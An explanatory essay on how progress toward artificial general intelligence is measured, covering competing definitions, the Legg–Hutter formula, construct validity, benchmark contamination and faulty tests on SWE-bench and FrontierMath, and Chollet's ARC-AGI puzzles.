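# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: the proposed capability measures and why there is no agreement on them

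## What AGI means and what a measure of progress toward it must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad and as strong as those of humans. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition or on a test for it. Companies, researchers and forecasters still make claims about how close AGI is, and they often support these claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

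The two earliest uses of the term "AGI" implied different tests, one of the work a system can do and one of its ability to learn. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind and a co-author of that paper, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. The book's description emphasized the capacity to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

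The definition of AGI has also narrowed, and each narrowing has brought AGI nearer without any change in the machines. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), the term at first covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed it to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" tasks among those.

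### Four families of definition

Most current definitions belong to one of four families, and each needs its own kind of test.

- Success across many environments. An agent is more intelligent the better it achieves goals in a wide range of situations. The test needs a large and varied collection of tasks and a rule for weighting them. It can do without humans altogether.
- Matching an educated adult. The system must equal a well-educated person across the range of human mental abilities. The test needs a list of those abilities, tasks for each, and scores from real people.
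- Efficient learning of new skills. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, locates intelligence in how efficiently a system acquires skills it did not have before. The test needs tasks that are new to the system, since prior practice would spoil the result.
- Doing most paid work. OpenAI's definition turns on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The test needs samples of real jobs and someone to judge the results as a client would.

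A system can do well on one of these definitions and badly on another. Suppose a program has learned from every textbook and can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions, but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game from a few rounds of play. It might go a long way toward meeting the paid-work definition but fail Chollet's.

Definitions within a family also set different thresholds. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists competing definitions in a table. Gary Marcus's requires flexibility and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", while another requires an AI that outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The term "human-level" obscures the large gap between an ordinary human and the best human at every skill.

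### The Legg–Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the many-environments family of definitions an exact mathematical form. In *Universal Intelligence*, they gathered informal definitions of intelligence from experts, took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalized each part of that phrase.

In their setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. The observation is how the coins land, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nearly any game, puzzle or exam can be described in this way.

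The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or probabilities for it. How the agent works inside makes no difference.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
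- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Because of the cap on rewards it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no such shortcut.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

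Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns before complicated ones will do well on average. Specialised agents score poorly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue would get almost no reward elsewhere. Its Υ is lower than that of a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

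Nobody can compute Υ. Finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, but no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop, so K can only be approximated. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so a real test could only sample them. Legg and Hutter accept these limits and present their formula as a definition that later researchers might use to build approximate tests.

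A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) for which the program is written. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here it appears in an exponent and can change the ranking of the agents.

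For example, suppose agent A earns the full reward in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 5 and 8 bits long, so A scores 1/32 and B scores 1/256. On another machine, the lengths are 8 and 5 bits, so B leads by the same margin even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could shift in this way, though they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the machine chosen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers proposals for singling out a natural machine, such as requiring that it translate easily to and from a standard one, and finds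 that they only shift the problem to choosing the standard machine.

The weights raise further concerns even when the machine is fixed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

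### Four choices behind every practical measure

Anyone who builds a usable measure has to use judgement where Legg and Hutter hoped to rely on a principle. The builder must choose some tasks from an unlimited number of possible ones, decide how much each counts, and choose a rule for combining the scores. If "human-level" is to mean anything, the builder also needs a human baseline, which is the human performance used for comparison.

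The baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. If the sample were professionals instead, the same AI score could look far less impressive. For example, a system that writes mediocre code does better than most adults, because most adults cannot program, but worse than most programmers. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by using an absolute scale. However, nobody knows where humans fall on that scale, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

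The rule for combining scores matters just as much. Suppose two systems are tested on law, mathematics and learning a new game. The first scores 90, 90 and 0, and the second scores 60 on all three. Both average 60, but the second ranks higher if the measure uses the weakest score, and the first ranks higher if it counts scores above 80. Uneven scores like the first system's, often called a jagged profile, are common in AI systems, so in practice the choice of rule can decide whether a system looks close to AGI.

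### Levels of AGI

One response is to stop looking for a single threshold. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The standards refer to skilled adults, a more demanding comparison group than the general public:

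| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none |
| 1, Emerging | short of the Competent standard |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and report that the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scheme. A system would have to match the median skilled adult on most tasks to count as "Competent AGI", so excelling in a few fields cannot make up for weakness in many others. The grid treats autonomy separately, as a matter of how people and systems work together, and does not require physical abilities.

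The grid clarifies many disputes about whether a system "is AGI", because the two sides may agree on the system's cell and disagree only about which cell should be called AGI. But the grid is a classification and does not include a test for placing systems in it. Morris and colleagues discuss what future benchmarks would have to do, but leave building them to others.

The original grid has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees based on the breadth of tasks mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had earlier added a "broad" column between the two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that the match between percentiles and levels needs further specification,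 and that no procedure determines who may revise the levels or the choice of benchmarks. A laboratory that builds AI systems wrote the scheme, and its revision remains tied to that laboratory. The grid therefore makes the four choices clearer without settling any of them.

### Construct validity

Making these choices produces a score, but it doesn't establish that the score measures intelligence. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and quotes their central point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score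 may be strong evidence for one conclusion and very weak evidence for another.

The evidence comes in several kinds:

- Content evidence concerns coverage. Do the test items represent all the important parts of the ability, or only those that are easy to score?
- Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with tests of different abilities. If a reasoning score rises and falls with a memory score, it may be a memory score.
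- Predictive evidence is success in forecasting performance outside the test. This property also goes by the name of predictive validity.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as parts of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues put prediction under a separate heading, criterion validity. They separate it because a user can rely on a test that reliably predicts the outcome they care about without settling what ability it measures. A law firm choosing drafting software, for example, needs only that prediction. Claims about AGI can rarely be supported this way, because there is no agreed outcome for the score to predict.

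Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. Psychologists have drawn such networks for human intelligence, linking, for example, arithmetic tests to working memory and matrix puzzles to fluid reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues note that no explicit network exists for AI and warn against assuming that the human one applies to AI systems.

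Many language model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) attribute such problems to a skipped step. Researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea like "reasoning" to a set of questions, without first writing down exactly what they mean by the word.

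### From an exam score to general intelligence

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a measurement from its interpretation and from the claims people base on it, and they show that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. Claims about AGI move away from the test in three stages: the system scored X on this test, it has ability Y, and it is closer to general intelligence. In an invented example, a system answers 150 of 200 multiple-choice questions from a bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, and scores 75%.

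Anyone can check that the system scored 75%, but even that claim holds only under certain conditions. One is that the questions, or close copies of them, were not in the system's training data. If they were, a problem known as contamination, the score may reflect recall of the answers, which is why Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that sets its memory, tools and prompts. Letting a model search a legal database changes what the exam tests, and Burnell and colleagues liken the effect to handing a person a calculator. The scoring may also be flawed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a check of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

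Suppose someone concludes that the system is good at legal reasoning. All four kinds of evidence bear on that conclusion. The content evidence is incomplete because multiple-choice questions don't test interviewing a client, finding the relevant facts in a heap of documents or noticing that a cited case does not exist. Convergent evidence would be high marks on other tests of legal reasoning, such as essays that lawyers grade without knowing who wrote them. Discriminant evidence could come from changing the facts in each question so that the correct answer changes too. If the score then dropped to 40%, much of the original 75% probably came from memory. Predictive evidence would show that systems with higher exam scores also write better briefs. Science News gave reason to doubt this in early 2025, when it reported that models that did well on professional exams still routinely fabricated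 information in legal briefs.

Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also read a map, follow a conversation and learn a new filing system, because people tend to have these abilities together. The exam therefore doesn't need to test human candidates for them. An AI system may have some of these abilities without the others, so passing the exam doesn't guarantee that it can do the things the exam leaves out.

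Even a good, fully validated result in law is therefore far from enough to show that the system is closer to general intelligence. That claim requires results across many unrelated abilities, a human baseline for each, and a defensible way to combine them. It also requires tests on which leading systems still score well below the maximum. Once their scores are close to the maximum, a condition known as saturation, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and a rise from 98% to 99% is almost no evidence of progress.

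How much a bar exam score shows about progress toward AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the exam is one of infinitely many environments and has a tiny weight because it is complex. Under the educated-adult definition, the score is partial evidence of knowledge and reasoning. If AGI is defined by paid work, the exam matters only so far as it predicts work that clients would pay for. On Chollet's view, a test that candidates spend months preparing for is close to the wrong kind of test, since a high score may show only how much they prepared.

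## Exam and problem-set scores: from MMLU to FrontierMath

The most familiar evidence about AI progress is a score on a fixed set of questions. Benchmark builders write or collect the questions and decide the correct answers in advance. They then test the model and report the share of questions it answers correctly.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer matches the answer key. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% used exact match at least in part.

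The score is an estimate, because different questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation and is about √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly. For a score of 88%, it is about 0.3 percentage points on an exam with 14,000 questions and about 5 points on a test with 43, so a five-point lead on the shorter test may be luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

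### Four benchmarks and their scores

MMLU, released in 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes that chief executives recited their companies' MMLU numbers to shareholders. The best models passed 90% in 2024, and the test is now mainly of historical interest.

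SWE-bench (2023) tests programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark's problems are fault reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects whose developers have since fixed the faults. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes all of a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone, while others check that nothing else has broken. The best model solved about 2% of the original problems in 2023. OpenAI then had engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 they considered fair as SWE-bench Verified.

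The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions written by experts in many academic fields. The two organizations rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which is partly why scores were low at launch.

FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems that the research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025.

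| Benchmark | Items | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | about 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | about 86% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | about 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (best model, February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 2,500 | under 10% (all models at launch, January 2025) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50, later 43 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

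The September 2026 scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest model. The first Tier 4 score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

For two of these gains, the earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable. The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam are for models without tools, while the later one is for a model with them. Epoch AI corrected and shortened Tier 4 between the two dates.

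Which company appears closer to AGI also depends on which of the two hardest exams is used. In OpenAI's results, Astra leads on Tier 4, with 97.6% against 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scores 57.2% and comes last of the four models listed, behind three of Anthropic's.

Models saturate these tests quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. According to QbitAI, Astra solved the last problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

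### Faulty questions and leaked answers

By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the problems. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

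- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the issue did not mention. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 26, the tests covered extra work. One issue described a single fault, but the tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because they were hard for o3. Still, the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already within three points of that.

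A model can beat that ceiling if it has seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. To see what models had memorised, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the developers' own fix or exact wording from the task. GPT-5 could see the fix while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given too much away. The results are good evidence that answers leaked, but they don't show how much the leaks raised scores.

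Outsiders can rarely check for contamination. Zhang and colleagues looked at 30 models in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* and found that the developers of only nine had released the training data or published figures on how much it overlapped with the tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

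The 80.3% score is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which could account for most of the 10.3 points above 70%. Part of the rapid rise in scores may therefore reflect lenient tests.

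FrontierMath also contained errors, although professional mathematicians wrote it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a June update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems. A model that answers correctly loses marks when the answer key is wrong, so some earlier low scores may have understated what the models could do.

The benchmark's funding raised a separate worry about contamination. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation, and that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer did not disclose this until OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score in December 2024. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Their account gives no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but readers of the score had to trust that it had not.

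### Whether the questions test the ability they name

A benchmark with a perfect answer key and no leaks can still test the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues' review of this problem, published in November 2025, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for mentions of benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189 papers, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

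For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what ability the benchmark claimed to test, how its builders chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what evidence they gave for their claims. A second reviewer sorted the responses into standard categories. Two people reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 after correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little.

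Bean and colleagues found a definition of the tested ability in 78% of papers, but nearly half of those papers used a contested one, so about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 53.4% that gave evidence of validity is a generous count, since it includes papers that simply suggested their design was closer to what users want.

The choice of tasks was often haphazard. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from whatever datasets were at hand. Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined range of tasks. Poor task selection can distort a score even when every question is sound. AIME, a mathematics competition that many AI benchmarks reuse, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it doesn't predict how well a language model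 will handle larger numbers, where such models often make mistakes.

### Why a finite test cannot stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can test general ability, however good its questions, because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to the circumstances in which people made it. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, therefore can't represent visual understanding in general. They compare benchmarks presented as general tests to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that is supposed to show "everything in the whole wide world". Its rooms are arbitrary, with one for carrots and another for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside.

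Raji and colleagues don't discuss AGI, but generality within a single skill, such as vision or language, which they consider the logically prior issue. Their argument seems to apply even more strongly to AGI, though. If no dataset can represent language ability in general, none can represent an intelligence that includes language ability and many other abilities.

A finite test can still be informative. A poll of 1,000 voters can tell us about millions because the pollster draws the sample at random from a known population. A benchmark can do the same for a well-defined range of tasks, such as faults in a certain kind of software. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that general intelligence covers, so nobody can draw a random sample from them. Raji and colleagues object to calling benchmarks "general" but don't deny that they are useful.

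Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when an inference from a benchmark carries over to other tasks. He calls an inference "projectible" if there is good reason to extend it from observed cases to a stated set of cases not yet observed. The idea comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined on or after that date.

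Benchmark scores are open to rival descriptions in the same way. A perfect score on FrontierMath fits the description "can do research mathematics". It also fits "can solve hard problems that have one checkable answer". The two agree on every problem in the test and part ways over a task like deciding which conjecture is worth a year's work. Adding more problems of the same kind would not tell them apart. Reynolds names four kinds of evidence that could help:

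- results on a sample of the tasks the claim is actually about
- experiments that deliberately change the features suspected of mattering
- background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter
- repetition with new kinds of task, other systems, or at other places and times

His main point is about chains of such inferences, and he puts it in a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

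Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is C₁ followed by C₂. Even if the evidence for each inference is good enough, the evidence for the two combined may not be.

For example, suppose a high SWE-bench score is good evidence that a model can fix other faults in similar projects, and a bank's trial has shown that its programmers save time when they review AI-written code. These findings don't establish that a model with a higher score will save the bank more time, because the first is about a model working alone on public Python code and the second is about people and software working together on the bank's own systems. Reynolds proposes checking each link between findings in five respects: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He cites companies that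 advertised their AI legal research tools as free of fabrications because of their design, though a later evaluation found fabrications in more than 17% of queries.

On this account, the claim that an exam score is evidence of progress toward AGI is incomplete until the speaker says which unobserved tasks they have in mind. Further testing can confirm or refute the claim only if those tasks are named.

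### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

Critics had made many of these complaints before. In The Markup's *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024), Maarten Sap, who co-created a benchmark, called benchmarks "pretty fundamentally broken". Hardt accepts nearly all of this criticism and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but he doesn't want to give them up. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are broken "but not unfixable".

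Benchmarks drove a decade of real progress in image recognition, even though researchers broke the statistical rules by repeatedly testing on the same public data. Hardt thinks this worked because benchmarks rank models reliably. A model's accuracy can change a lot on a similar dataset, but the better model usually stays better. In one check, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, and trained the main image-recognition designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

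Developers train language models on huge and often undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have had far more practice for a particular test than another. Hardt compares the two models to two students, the weaker of whom crammed for the exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed training every model on the same task-specific material before the test, so that all of them get the same practice. After this adjustment, most reported cases of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, disappeared.

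Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the repair on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the two shares are equal. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

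This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, at least for the models tested. Those models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice and had at least 1,000 training examples, whereas Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems in all. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a variant that needs no training data and brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

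The repair also doesn't work for averages over many different tests, which are the natural candidates for measuring generality. Hardt compares these averages to elections, where every rule for combining votes has flaws. The more varied the tests, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

Even a completely reliable ranking of models would leave AGI claims hard to support. It could show that this year's model is better than last year's, but showing that a model is close to human level requires measuring its distance from a fixed point. That measurement depends on absolute scores, which Hardt says don't replicate.

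### Open problems as an alternative to exams

Finally, Hardt worries that models are surpassing the people who write and mark the tests. Unsolved mathematical problems seem to avoid this problem, since they have no known answer that could leak and no maximum score. Mathematicians can also check a proof without an answer key.

OpenAI reported two such results when it released Astra. The first concerns small gaps between primes. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped bring it down to 186. The second result concerns unusually large gaps between primes, and improves a part of the bound that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs.

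If the proofs are right, the objections about contamination and saturation don't apply to these results. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist yet. It may have learned the methods from earlier papers, but human mathematicians also learn that way.

Open problems are worse measures than exams in some ways, though. An exam score counts failures as well as successes. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many open problems Astra attempted, so the two successes might have come from a few attempts or from thousands. Open problems also vary in difficulty, and some stay open mainly because few people have worked on them. The statement that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186 also leaves it unclear how much of the work people did.

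Open problems don't answer the objection about generality either. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, people often have to figure out what needs doing, and they may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. An open conjecture is far harder than an exam question, but it has an exact statement, and experts can agree on whether a proof is correct. The new bound shows that a system can contribute to number theory at a level few people reach. Concluding from it that the same system could run a school or sort out a dispute between neighbours would require the same kinds of evidence that Reynolds asks for with exams.

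## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

Hardt deals with unequal practice by giving every model the same training before the test. In 2019, François Chollet had instead proposed testing systems on tasks they could not have practised and measuring how efficiently they learn them.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet starts from the fact that a developer can make a program skilled at any fixed task, either by writing expert knowledge into it or by training it on a vast number of examples. The skill may then owe more to the developer's preparation than to the program's ability to cope with something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run his tests, adds that unlimited training data hides how well a system can generalize.

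Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His definition takes account of three things:

- Priors are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from a programmer.
- Experience is the data or practice it uses on the way to the skill.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from what the priors and experience already cover.

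In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 rounds and the other after two million. They would get the same score on a test of card-playing skill, but the first would score far higher under Chollet's formula. A program whose author had written the winning strategy into it would score close to zero, because it had nothing left to learn.

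The full formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can compute it exactly. A practical test has to hold some of the terms roughly constant and measure the rest.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether the definition captures the broad everyday notion of intelligence, though it accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The definition also leaves out how well a program does its job, which matters to many users. A hospital that needs a program to read scans wants accurate readings and has little reason to care how many scans the program studied first.

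### The grid puzzles

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public practice puzzles, the first grid is 3 by 3 cells and the second is 9 by 9. The second grid divides into nine blocks, one for each cell of the first. Wherever the first grid has a coloured cell, the matching block contains a copy of the whole first grid, and the other blocks are empty. For example, if only the centre and one corner of the first grid are coloured, the second grid contains two copies of it, one in the centre and one in that corner.

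The format is meant to control the terms in Chollet's formula. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as object persistence, basic shapes and symmetry, so people and machines need roughly the same priors. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. Each also has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private, which should make memorised answers useless.

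ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, keeping the grids but using more complicated rules that often require several steps. According to the foundation's technical paper on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 Kaggle contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in the foundation's 2024 competition was 53.5%, from test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters using each puzzle's examples before it answers. Models that reason at length before answering made the breakthrough, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March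 2026. In OpenAI's own results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose within its first year. When the foundation's 2025 competition closed, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for $30 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry reached 24% on a budget of roughly 42 cents a puzzle. Percentages alone do not show these differences in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

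### Small solvers and prepared models

Some of the programs that do well on the grid puzzles are tiny and can do nothing else. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 competition winner used a model with 4 billion parameters, also small by current standards, and trained it on many artificial puzzles. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general intelligence if a network that cannot read a sentence can solve nearly half of the test.

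Chollet's definition partly answers this objection, because his formula discounts a specialised solver's results to reflect its designer's knowledge of the puzzles and its training on similar ones. The published percentage does not include this discount. A score of 45% would be much stronger evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar tasks if it had no previous exposure to grid puzzles than if it had been built to solve them.

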